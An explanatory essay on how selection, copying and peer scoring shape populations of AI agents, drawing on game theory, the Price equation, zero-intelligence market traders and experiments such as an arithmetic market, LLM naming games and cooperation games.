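If X, Y and Z are rock, paper and scissors, the three payoffs on the left are all losses and add up to 0, while the three on the right are all wins and add up to 6, so the game fails the test. A game where both players in a pair always get the same amount passes, because each payoff on the left has an equal one on the right. Passing means the game has a potential, which guarantees that the population will settle, but populations also settle in some games that fail. For example, the version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win gains more than a loss takes away fails the test, yet the population still spirals in to equal shares.

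Agents that never meet can also affect one another's scores. Suppose each agent uses one of two servers, and users keep the faster agents. One server always takes 1 second. The other's delay in seconds equals the share of agents using it, so it takes 0.5 seconds if half of them do. This server is faster until everyone is on it, so selection moves everyone there and the average delay is 1 second. If the agents were split evenly, the average would be 0.75 seconds. Sandholm shows that congestion games like this have a potential, but that increasing it doesn't generally lead to the best result. Increasing the potential improves average payoffs when all the options are equally sensitive to congestion, but here only the second server slows down as more agents use it.

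Sandholm also notes that a planner can create a potential by making transfers between players. Transfers can also move the peak of an existing potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that whenever a defector exploits a cooperator, a referee takes 3 of the defector's 5 units and gives them to the victim. The cooperator now gets 3 and the defector 2. Cooperators' fitness is 3 whatever the mix, while defectors' is 1 + p, so cooperation spreads instead. Each pair still earns the same total, so mean fitness is still 1 + 3p − p². The referee has reversed the population's direction without changing any agent. But the referee has to recognise defection, which may be hard if agents can hide it.

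### Selection within and between groups

Cooperators can also spread without a referee if agents are divided into groups and the more cooperative groups leave more copies. Selection can then favour defectors within every group but cooperators overall.

The usual tool for separating the two effects is the Price equation. According to *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), essentially all modern discussions of group selection derive from the work of George Price and its development by W. D. Hamilton in the 1970s. For groups it takes the form

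w̄ × Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)

Here p is the share of cooperators in a group, w is the group's mean fitness, and Δp is the change in its share of cooperators over a round. The bars and the E denote averages over all groups, weighted by group size. The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators tend to leave more copies, so it measures selection between groups. The last term measures the effect of selection within groups.

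Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, one with 8 cooperators and the other with 2. Everyone benefits from the cooperators in their own group, but cooperating has a cost:

fitness = 1 + 5 × (group's share of cooperators) − 1 if the agent cooperates

In the more cooperative group, cooperators have a fitness of 4 and defectors 5. The 8 cooperators leave 32 copies and the 2 defectors leave 10, so the share of cooperators falls from 80% to 76%. In the other group, cooperators have a fitness of 1 and defectors 2. The 2 cooperators leave 2 copies and the 8 defectors leave 16, so the share of cooperators falls from 20% to 11%. But across both groups, 34 of the 60 agents are now cooperators, so their share has risen from 50% to 57%.

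The Price equation shows how this happens. The groups' mean fitnesses are 4.2 and 1.8, and the average is 3. The covariance is

(1.2 × 0.3 + (−1.2) × (−0.3)) / 2 = 0.36

The within-group term is −0.16. Adding the two terms gives 0.20, and dividing by 3 gives a rise of 6.7 percentage points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes it in a model where one strain's share falls in every group but rises when the groups are pooled. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* describes a similar conflict in real organisms, where bacteria that help their colony swarm benefit the colony as a whole but are outcompeted by other bacteria within it.

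If the two groups simply keep growing, the gain doesn't last. The overall share of cooperators rises to 63% and then 64% over the next two rounds, but falls to 60% in the fourth round and 53% in the fifth. By the twelfth it is below 1%. The more cooperative group soon makes up almost the whole population, so selection between groups has little effect, while selection within that group reduces its share of cooperators every round.

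Forming new groups can raise overall cooperation, but only if the groups differ enough in their share of cooperators. With this payoff rule, the variance in that share between groups must be more than a fifth of p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall share of cooperators. At the start, the variance was 0.09 and the threshold was 0.05. If the 60 agents were randomly reassigned to six groups of ten after the first round, the variance would be only about 0.02, and cooperation would fall on average from 57% to about 52% in the next round. If cooperators were instead grouped with cooperators and defectors with defectors, it would rise to 87%.

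The same condition appears in work on microbes. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* shows that cooperation can increase overall when groups vary substantially in their share of cooperators, but not when their shares are similar. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* studies cooperators that die to help others. The two terms balanced at a mean group size of about 1.5, and above that size groups were too mixed for cooperation to persist.

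A company choosing among teams of AI agents could avoid the loss within groups by copying each team with its mix unchanged. In the two-group example, this would raise cooperation from 50% to 62% in one round. Eventually every team would resemble the better one, and cooperation would stop rising at 80% unless the copying sometimes produced teams with a different mix. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* points out that selecting groups instead of individuals favours behaviour that helps the group, whether or not its members understand why.

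*From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the Price equation to economic organisations, where departments, teams and firms compete while selection also goes on inside each of them. The equation can separate the effects of selection between groups from those of selection within them, but it can't predict which will be larger. It is a mathematical identity, so it holds for every population, including those that cycle. Predicting what a population will do also requires knowing how agents earn their scores and which group each agent ends up in.

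### Consistent judges with inconsistent rankings

Judges can produce a rock-paper-scissors game without intending to. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority votes can go round in a circle even when each voter's preferences are perfectly consistent. Suppose three judges rank three AI agents as follows:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
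| 2 | Agent B | Agent C | Agent A |
| 3 | Agent C | Agent A | Agent B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each variant therefore beats one of the others two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. If the number of copies of a variant depends on winning such votes, and a win again scores 2 and a loss 0, then A, B and C have the same payoffs as in rock-paper-scissors. The population cycles even though the judges' preferences stay fixed.

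If the judges hold a knockout instead, the winner depends on the schedule. When A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. When B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. When A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B. The winner is therefore evidence of the schedule rather than of any goal the population has.

Such cycles needn't be common. If three judges each ranked three agents at random, 12 of the 216 equally likely sets of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Judges who share a standard should disagree less than random ones. But a population may go through thousands of comparisons between many variants, so even a fairly rare cycle could matter.

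Grades can avoid the problem. If each judge marks every output on a fixed scale, without comparing it with the others, the total marks put the agents in a consistent order. An agent's fitness then doesn't depend on the rest of the population, as long as the judges stay the same. But if the judges are members of the population, selection also changes who is judging. For example, if agents give high marks only to work in their own style, a common style has an advantage because more judges share it. The result resembles the format game, in which the variant that starts with enough support wins.

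### Which arrangements give a population a stable goal?

The clearest case is a fixed outside standard applied to each agent's own work. The best variant by that standard comes to dominate any population that includes it at the start, though a small population may lose it by chance. If someone changes the standard, the population moves toward a different variant. Both results must hold if selection supplies the goal.

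When agents share their payoffs, the population reliably comes to agree, but what it agrees on depends on where it starts. We can reasonably say that the population has the goal of using a common format, since this predicts the outcome from almost any starting mix. But if one population settles on B, we shouldn't conclude that its goal was B, because another population with the same scoring rule might settle on A.

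A population playing the prisoner's dilemma has a more definite endpoint than one playing the format game, because any mix with some defectors ends in universal defection. If stable direction is enough for a goal, this population has a goal that works against all its members. An observer who assumed that its goal was to earn as much as possible would predict the opposite of what happens. Identifying a system-level goal therefore requires working out which mixes the payoffs push the population towards, as well as knowing what each member earns.

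Scoring whole groups can give a population a cooperative goal, but only while something keeps the groups different and makes them compete. If a company stopped comparing its teams and instead copied the highest earners within each team, its population would soon shift away from cooperation.

A scoring rule that works like rock-paper-scissors usually doesn't push the population toward any single strategy, and at best the population settles into a stable mixture. This can happen even to a population that seemed to have a clear goal. When only rock and scissors are present, rock takes over every time, so an observer could reasonably call an all-rock population the system-level goal. Adding a single agent that plays paper is enough to end rock's dominance. If every replacement agent has a new prompt, as in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, nobody can be sure that such an agent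 won't appear.

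## Experiments with agents that are never told what is rewarded

In the arithmetic market, an agent's earnings don't depend on what the other nineteen agents do, which avoids the complications of scoring by peers. This makes the market a good test of whether selection alone can change a population of language models.

Each run lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all twenty agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers every round. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and never found out whether they had been right. Pilgrim and colleagues switched off the model's extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, so an agent had to write any working into its reply. The first prompts were all rewordings of one short text, which told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit its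 answer with a particular tool.

The researchers ran the population under three conditions, ten times each. The accuracy market was the version with a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. The token market paid the same 100 units per answer and didn't fine agents for wrong answers, but it charged them 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The neutral control had no money, and a program replaced two randomly chosen agents each round.

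An agent needed to get 80% of its answers right to break even in the accuracy market, or to write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. In round 1, the agents were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per answer. At those rates, an agent lost an average of 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market. The two markets therefore put nearly equal pressure on their populations, which were almost identical.

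| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Every run of the token market ended with lower accuracy and lower token use than every run of the accuracy market. By the final rounds, prompts in the accuracy market instructed agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations. One prompt in the token market began "You are a silent calculator", and another made silence mandatory.

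The token market probably hadn't finished changing. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, while the average agent in the accuracy market was making 70. Over the whole experiment, about two agents went bankrupt per round in the token market, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market.

In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from just one of the original twenty. This never happened in the neutral control, even though it replaced agents at almost the same rate. But by the end of a neutral run, luck alone had left an average of only 6.7 of the original twenty agents with descendants, so the loss of most lines of descent is not in itself evidence of selection.

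### What changed without selection

In the neutral control, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points although no agent gained anything by being accurate. The rise was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold before Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for having run twelve tests (p = 0.039), but not afterward (p = 0.117). They don't rule out a bias in the rewording. One plausible cause is that a language model asked to vary the prompt of an arithmetic service tends to add sensible advice about arithmetic.

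The comparison with the control suggests that selection accounts for roughly 27 points of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market, since that was the gap between the two conditions in the final round (p = 0.041). This estimate is rough because the program reworded prompts almost three times as often in the control as in the accuracy market. If rewording tends to raise accuracy, the control had more chances to benefit from it, and selection may have contributed more than 27 points.

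The evidence for selection is much stronger in the token market. Agents were replaced at about the same rate as in the control, but accuracy and token use both moved in the opposite direction from the control's. The researchers could attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The exception was the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which ended at 443, not significantly different from the control's 383.

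### Why accuracy collapsed when nobody charged for it

Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, which means that variation in token use statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was nearly as strong within the neutral control as within either market, so selection didn't create it.

Writing down partial results helps a language model with arithmetic because it produces one token at a time and can use anything it has already written. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand takes 25 single-digit multiplications, plus a lot of adding. An agent that writes none of this down has to produce a ten-digit answer straight away. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models without extended reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication,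 and that they improved at multiplication only when they could use a large number of reasoning tokens.

Biologists call traits that change together in this way correlated traits. The Price equation shows how selection on one affects the other. If agents are the units instead of groups, and copying is exact, the change in a trait's average is

change in average = Cov(w, trait) / w̄

where w is fitness. The formula doesn't require the trait to cause fitness. It requires only that the two vary together.

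Suppose half the agents show their working, write 400 tokens and are right 80% of the time. The other half write 100 tokens and are right 10% of the time. If tokens are expensive, each agent of the first kind might leave one copy and each agent of the second kind two. Average token use then falls from 250 to 200, and average accuracy falls from 45% to 33%. If both kinds had been right 45% of the time, token use would have fallen by the same amount and accuracy wouldn't have changed.

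Shorter answers don't always reduce accuracy this much. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), GPT-4o Mini solved 28% of a set of school-level maths problems when it gave answers of about 6 tokens with no working, and 94.6% when it wrote 292 tokens. It solved 92% with 77 tokens when the prompt restricted its working to numbers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that accuracy collapsed suddenly when models had too few tokens, but also that one model solved a division problem in 47 tokens while its reasoning version used 1,456. A terse but accurate prompt might have been possible in the arithmetic market too. But under a charge for tokens alone, it would have had no advantage over a silent prompt, which used even fewer tokens.

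Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up that both charges agents for tokens and fines them for wrong answers. Their averages allow a rough prediction. By the final round, agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. With a fine of 500 units per wrong answer, the extra accuracy would save 420 units a round. If agents earned enough to stay in business, selection should favour showing the working as long as a token cost less than about 1.5 units. This depends on someone checking the answers, though. Most real AI systems have some cost or limit on tokens, but many of their customers can't or don't verify the work.

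### Did the optimisation happen above the individual agent?

Pilgrim and colleagues describe the result as a collective optimisation process that operates above the level of individual agents. In one sense, this is clearly right. The population improved even though no agent improved during its lifetime, since each agent's prompt stayed the same and it got no feedback. Under this design, agents also could not have worked out the payment rule and adapted to it.

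The agents did nothing together, though the word "collective" could suggest that they did. They never traded, talked or judged one another's work. The researchers could have run each agent on a separate computer and compared their balances afterwards. The process above the agents was the program that paid, removed and copied them, and people had chosen all its rules.

The researchers acknowledge that the design resembles an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the ones that score well. Engineers already use tools of this kind, such as EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder, to improve prompts. If an engineer used EvoPrompt to find the shortest workable prompt, most people would say the goal was the engineer's. Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish their work from these tools because selection came from market dynamics rather than a specified measure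 of fitness. The difference seems small, since they wrote the market's payment rule themselves. They also chose the task because they expected accuracy and token use to be linked.

The experiment meets one of the two requirements for saying that selection supplies a population's goal, since changing the rule changed where the population ended up. The other requirement is that populations with different starting members should end up in the same place. The experiment meets this only partly, because its ten runs started from different rewordings of one prompt and all used the same model.

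### Traders that bid at random

Even without selection, a population can reach an outcome that none of its members seeks. In the late 1980s, Shyam Sunder taught a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote programs to trade in a simulated market. The students wanted to compete against a program of his. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he and Dan Gode wrote one that chose its prices at random, a strategy that took a single line of code.

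Six buyers and six sellers used this program in a double auction, where buyers make bids, sellers make offers, and a trade happens when a bid and an offer meet. Each buyer had a private value for the good, and each seller a private cost. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and 200, and a buyer bid a random amount between 0 and its value. The traders didn't remember or learn anything, and nobody copied the successful ones.

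*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared these constrained traders with business students and with unconstrained random traders, which could pick any price, even one that meant a loss. It measured efficiency, the total gains from trade as a share of the largest possible total. Suppose two buyers value a good at 100 and 60, and two sellers can supply it at costs of 40 and 80. The best outcome is a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller, which gains 60 at any price. If the first buyer instead trades with the second seller, and the second buyer with the first seller, each trade gains 20. No trader loses money, but the total is only 40, so the market is 67% efficient.

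*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the average efficiencies in five markets with different supply and demand:

| Market | Unconstrained random traders | Constrained random traders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

The constrained traders did about as well as people in four markets and better in the fifth. Sunder and Gode assumed their software had a mistake and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

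Part of the explanation is that random bids still depend on how much the bidder values the good. A buyer who values it at 100 bids 50 on average, and one who values it at 60 bids 30. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs therefore tend to trade first. As they leave the market, the range of possible prices narrows towards the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers will supply.

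Unlike the firms in Alchian's argument, none of the traders went out of business. The same twelve were still choosing prices at random at the end. Someone who saw only the final figures might have guessed that competition had eliminated the bad traders.

### Was it the market or the traders?

Gode and Sunder attributed the high efficiency mostly to the market's structure, and critics have challenged this. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, by an amount they could predict from probabilities alone. They also designed traders with a simple form of learning, which produced results much closer to people's. Efficiency also doesn't measure how the gains are divided. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that Gode and Sunder themselves found that constrained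 random traders' profits were further from their equilibrium levels than people's were.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object to calling the constraint a rule of the market. A market can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because that value is private. In their view, Gode and Sunder had built a form of rationality into the traders by making them refuse any trade that would leave them worse off. They also deny that prices converged with the constrained random traders. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with these traders and 1.70 with people.

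Sunder thinks the no-loss condition is so weak that it barely differs from the limits that markets impose anyway. The efficiency figures support his critics. In one market, the unconstrained traders achieved less than half the possible gains using the same auction, so the auction's rules aren't enough by themselves.

Still, avoiding losses is very different from trying to maximise everyone's combined gains, and no trader knew enough to calculate that total, let alone pursue it. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that Gode and Sunder later varied the rules of exchange while keeping random traders, and found that collecting all the bids and offers before matching them increased efficiency. The outcome therefore depended on both a modest restriction on each trader and the rules for matching them.

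### Finding out where a direction comes from

Copying can also push a population in a particular direction, as the neutral control suggested. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), each language model in a chain wrote its own version of the text it received from the previous one. Biases too small to notice in a single version could build up along the chain and draw texts towards a particular level of toxicity, positivity, difficulty or length. This effect was stronger for toxicity than for length. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite short programs, without scoring or selecting them. The programs still converged on recurring forms and stopped becoming more diverse, and some chains alternated between forms.

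Rules of exchange, biased copying and selection could all affect the efficiency of a market in which AI agents trade with one another. Suppose efficiency rises from 90% to 97% over 25 rounds. A researcher could rerun the market without replacing any agents. If agents with fixed prompts and no memory still reach 90%, selection isn't needed to explain that level of efficiency. If a neutral control rises to 94%, that would suggest that biased copying accounts for some of the increase above 90%. A third run could keep selection but copy prompts word for word. This would remove any bias from rewording, but selection could then only choose among the original prompts.

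The timing of a change also helps identify its cause. Ladley points out that random traders start converging afresh each trading day, while people learn from one day to the next and soon begin close to the equilibrium price. An effect of the exchange rules alone should therefore appear on the first day and not build up afterwards. A steady improvement over many days suggests learning, selection or biased copying. The arithmetic market needed only the neutral control, because its agents couldn't learn and had no exchange rules to affect them.

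Selection can also undermine the efficiency that a market's rules produce. In 1990, the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for programs trading in a double auction. The winner, written by Todd Kaplan, let other programs negotiate and took the deal once a bid and an offer were close. Rust and colleagues then ran evolutionary versions in which profitable strategies became more common. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* recounts that Kaplan's strategy did well while it was one of many, but became much less efficient once most traders used it, and the population went through repeated ups and downs. Random traders who only avoided losses had kept their market close to full efficiency, whereas copying the most profitable traders could make a market less efficient.

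## Experiments with agents scored by other agents

The agents in the arithmetic market worked alone and never found out what earned money. In the experiments below, agents' scores depend on what other agents do or decide, but the researchers also tell the agents more. All of them know their task, and most know how they earn points. If such a population produces an unexpected result, selection may be the cause, but so may the goals that the researchers gave its members.

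### Conventions without selection

In the simplest of these experiments, agents are scored by their peers but never copied or removed. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. A program picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions. The instructions told it to collect as many points as it could, given how the other player behaved, and didn't mention a wider population.

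With every model, the populations still came to agree on a single letter. The agents ran on three versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model, or on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now outdated. Populations settled on a convention within 15 rounds with every model except the oldest, and populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. The game resembles the earlier example of two data formats, except that the agents change their own choices rather than being replaced.

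Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from half. After one interaction, the agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, and they still had no overall preference. By the third interaction, they chose M 56% of the time.

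The preference for M arose because agents responded differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. If an agent chose M while its partner chose Q, then chose Q while its partner chose M, its next choice was M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, its next choice was Q only 45% of the time. An early lead for M then grew because agents that had seen more of M were more likely to choose it.

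Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because agents tested alone seem to have none, but they tested only each agent's first choice. An agent's policy also includes how it responds to each possible history, and the asymmetry was already present in those responses. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measured how single agents respond to every possible memory in a game with two words. Simulations built from these responses closely matched groups of real models, so the group's behaviour could be predicted from its members' policies, though not from their first choices.

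Those opening preferences could differ from the group's eventual choice. Single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest groups compared and every run in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

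A large population of this kind moves reliably towards one outcome, but the scoring rule doesn't determine which. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations made up of agents of a single model converged on "her" for two models and on "his" for two others, although individual agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences. The result changed when the members changed and the rule stayed the same, so this kind of population fails one of the two requirements for saying that selection or scoring supplied its goal.

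Agreement doesn't even need points. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, ran a naming game without rewards, in which agents simply heard one another's choices, and GPT-4o populations still reached consensus. His explanation is that listeners treat a chance choice as evidence. If x is the probability that an agent would say "dog", and it hears a word from another agent, its new probability is

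x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

where y is 1 if the word was "dog" and 0 if it was "cat", and α is how strongly the agent adapts. With x = 0.5 and α = 0.2, hearing "dog" raises x to 0.6, and the agent is then more likely to pass "dog" on. If agents could transmit their exact probabilities instead of single words, a population that started at 50% would stay there.

Tanaka calls this process memetic drift and proposes it as a baseline for detecting real biases. The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "cat" won consistently with 800. Chance fluctuations matter less in a large population, so a slight bias can decide the result.

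### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues also tested how well conventions survive a disturbance. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then introduced some agents that always chose the other. They counted the convention as overturned once 95% of recent interactions succeeded with the new letter.

The share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. In some Llama 3 populations, 2% was enough, or one agent in 48. Some Llama 2 populations needed 67%, or 16 agents in 24. Llama 3.1 populations dropped the weaker of the two conventions without any stubborn agents. Earlier experiments with people had put the threshold at about 25%. In general, the letter that was more likely to become the convention from a fresh start was also harder to replace.

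If one agent can permanently redirect a population, there is little reason to say the population has the goal of using its current letter. There is more reason to say so if the population returns to that letter against heavy opposition, at least on the predictive view. Newer models still tend to follow the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a 2026 study of group opinion, covers GPT-5 mini and two other recent models. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about as strong or increased slightly, while the models' own biases tended to weaken.

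### Generosity under selection

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) added selection to a game between agents. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round they form pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give away. The other receives twice that amount. The roles reverse in the next round, and no agent meets the same partner again.

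An agent can therefore gain from generosity only through its reputation. A donor sees what share the recipient gave away last time, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. This continues for ten generations.

If every donor gave away everything, half the agents would hold 30 units each after the first round and the others nothing. The amount held by each agent in the richer half would then double every round, reaching 61,440 after the twelfth, for an average of 30,720 across all agents. Because the last recipients end up richer, an agent could survive because of its place in the schedule. To prevent this, Vallinder and Hughes run the game twice in each generation, with every agent receiving last in one of the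 two games, and average the results.

The agents know from their instructions that their goal is to end with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half will survive. An agent could work out that a good reputation would help it, so cooperation wouldn't have to come from selection.

The three models behaved very differently over five runs each. Average resources rose across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in every run with GPT-4o. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved and then crashed. Developers have since replaced all three models, so we can infer little about current agents from this ranking. But it is another case in which the same scoring rule led to different results depending on the population's members.

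Claude's success also depended on how much its first generation gave away. The average was 50%, 53% and 54% in the three runs that became cooperative, and 44% and 47% in the two that didn't. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population can't become cooperative if it starts below some threshold. Such a threshold would fit the format example, where each convention needs enough initial support, but five runs are too few to establish that it exists.

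Adding an option to punish produced even larger differences. Donors could now spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents almost never did this, yet they ended up richer on average than without the option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

### Selection or rewriting?

The donor game has no neutral control, so it is unclear how much of the change came from selection. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. The models may have added their own leanings whenever they rewrote a strategy.

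Suppose that a generation gives away 50% on average, that the six survivors give 52%, and that the six new agents give 56%. The next generation's average is 54%. Selection accounts for 2 points of the 4-point rise, because the survivors were 2 points more generous than their generation. Rewriting accounts for the other 2, because half the population is new and gives 4 points more than the survivors. If the survivors had given 50% and the new agents 56%, the average would still have risen to 53%, without any selection for generosity.

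Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such a bias, but they found some evidence of selection. In six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run, survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. But these were each model's most successful runs, and other runs might look different.

A control like the one Pilgrim and colleagues ran would keep the instructions the same but choose the six survivors at random. The agents would still believe that the richest survived, so they would have the same reason to build a good reputation. Any difference between the two versions would come from selection, not from the agents' reasoning about it.

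### Imitation among 512 simulated users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided biased rewriting by having three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, write every strategy in advance. Each model received the rules of a game and one of two attitudes. Collective prompts asked for an altruistic or prosocial strategy, for example, while Selfish prompts asked for an opportunistic or self-interested one. The model described its strategy in English and then turned it into a short program. This produced 9,216 programs, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

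These programs then played on behalf of 512 simulated users, each with a chosen model and attitude. In every generation, each user played in at least four games, then compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer. It copied the peer's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 50%. Even the largest possible advantage raises it only to 73%, so selection in any one generation is gentle, but each run lasted 2,000 generations. A user who copied a peer didn't get the peer's program. It drew a new one from the pool for that model and attitude.

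The users played three games. In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and the contributions are doubled and shared equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 more unit. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back unless they take too much. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is scaled from the worst possible total to the best.

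| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The missing neutral run is less of a problem here because its result can be estimated. Besides imitating others, users occasionally changed attitude at random, and a change was equally likely in either direction. If payoffs had not affected copying, about half the users would therefore have been Collective on average. The share in large groups was far lower, at 9% to 19%, which suggests selection. The results for public goods and common pool games in groups of four are much closer to half.

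Willis and colleagues think selection between groups probably protected cooperation in the smaller groups. If half the users are Collective, 1 in 16 groups of four will be all Collective, and such groups can do very well, while a group of 64 would almost never be all Collective.

The payoffs in the public goods game also change with group size. A player who contributes 1 unit to a group of four gets back 2/4 = 0.5, for a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64, the player gets back 2/64 = 0.03, for a net loss of 0.97. Players therefore gain more by not contributing in a large group, whether or not groups compete. One way to separate the two effects would be to multiply contributions by 32 in groups of 64, which would bring the net loss back to 0.5.

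No strategy in this experiment aims at poor results for everyone, but the large groups reliably produce them, much as defectors take over in the prisoner's dilemma. The members do start with goals, though, and many run programs that a model wrote after being prompted to be selfish. Selection made those programs common, and their effects on one another produced the poor results.

### When a larger population favours a different model

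*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) kept the group size at six and varied the population size instead. In its collective-risk game, each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

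Within any one group, whoever contributes less earns more, because the players share the same success or failure. If player i contributes xᵢ in total and player j contributes xⱼ, then

i's expected payoff − j's expected payoff = c × (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where c is 1 if the group reached the target and 1 − p if it didn't. This is true even when the lower contribution caused the failure.

Suppose five players each contribute 20 units, but the sixth skips the last round and contributes only 18. The pool reaches 118 and misses the target. With p = 0.9, the five each have an expected payoff of 20 × 0.1 = 2, while the sixth has 22 × 0.1 = 2.2. If the sixth had contributed 2 more units, the group would have met the target and every player would have kept 20. Skipping the round lowered the sixth player's expected payoff by 17.8 and each of the others' by 18, so in a population of only these six, it is the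 fittest member.

In a population of 30, most players who contribute fairly don't meet the one who skips. If groups form at random, each fair player has a 5/29 chance, or about 17%, of being in its group. A fair player's average payoff is then 0.17 × 2 + 0.83 × 20, or about 16.9, compared with 2.2 for the player who skips. Selection now strongly favours fair players, although nobody has changed strategy and the rules within each group are the same.

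Real models produced a similar pattern. When the pool needed one more equal share from each agent to reach the target in the last round, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing in 92% of cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed nothing in 0.1%. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs of five models in groups made up of one or two of the models, then calculated which model would spread if agents tended to imitate those with higher payoffs. They didn't run a population in which agents copied one another. In a population of six, Qwen did best. In a population of 30, Qwen still did best at low risk, but Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. This switch to Gemini occurred with as few as seven or eight agents.

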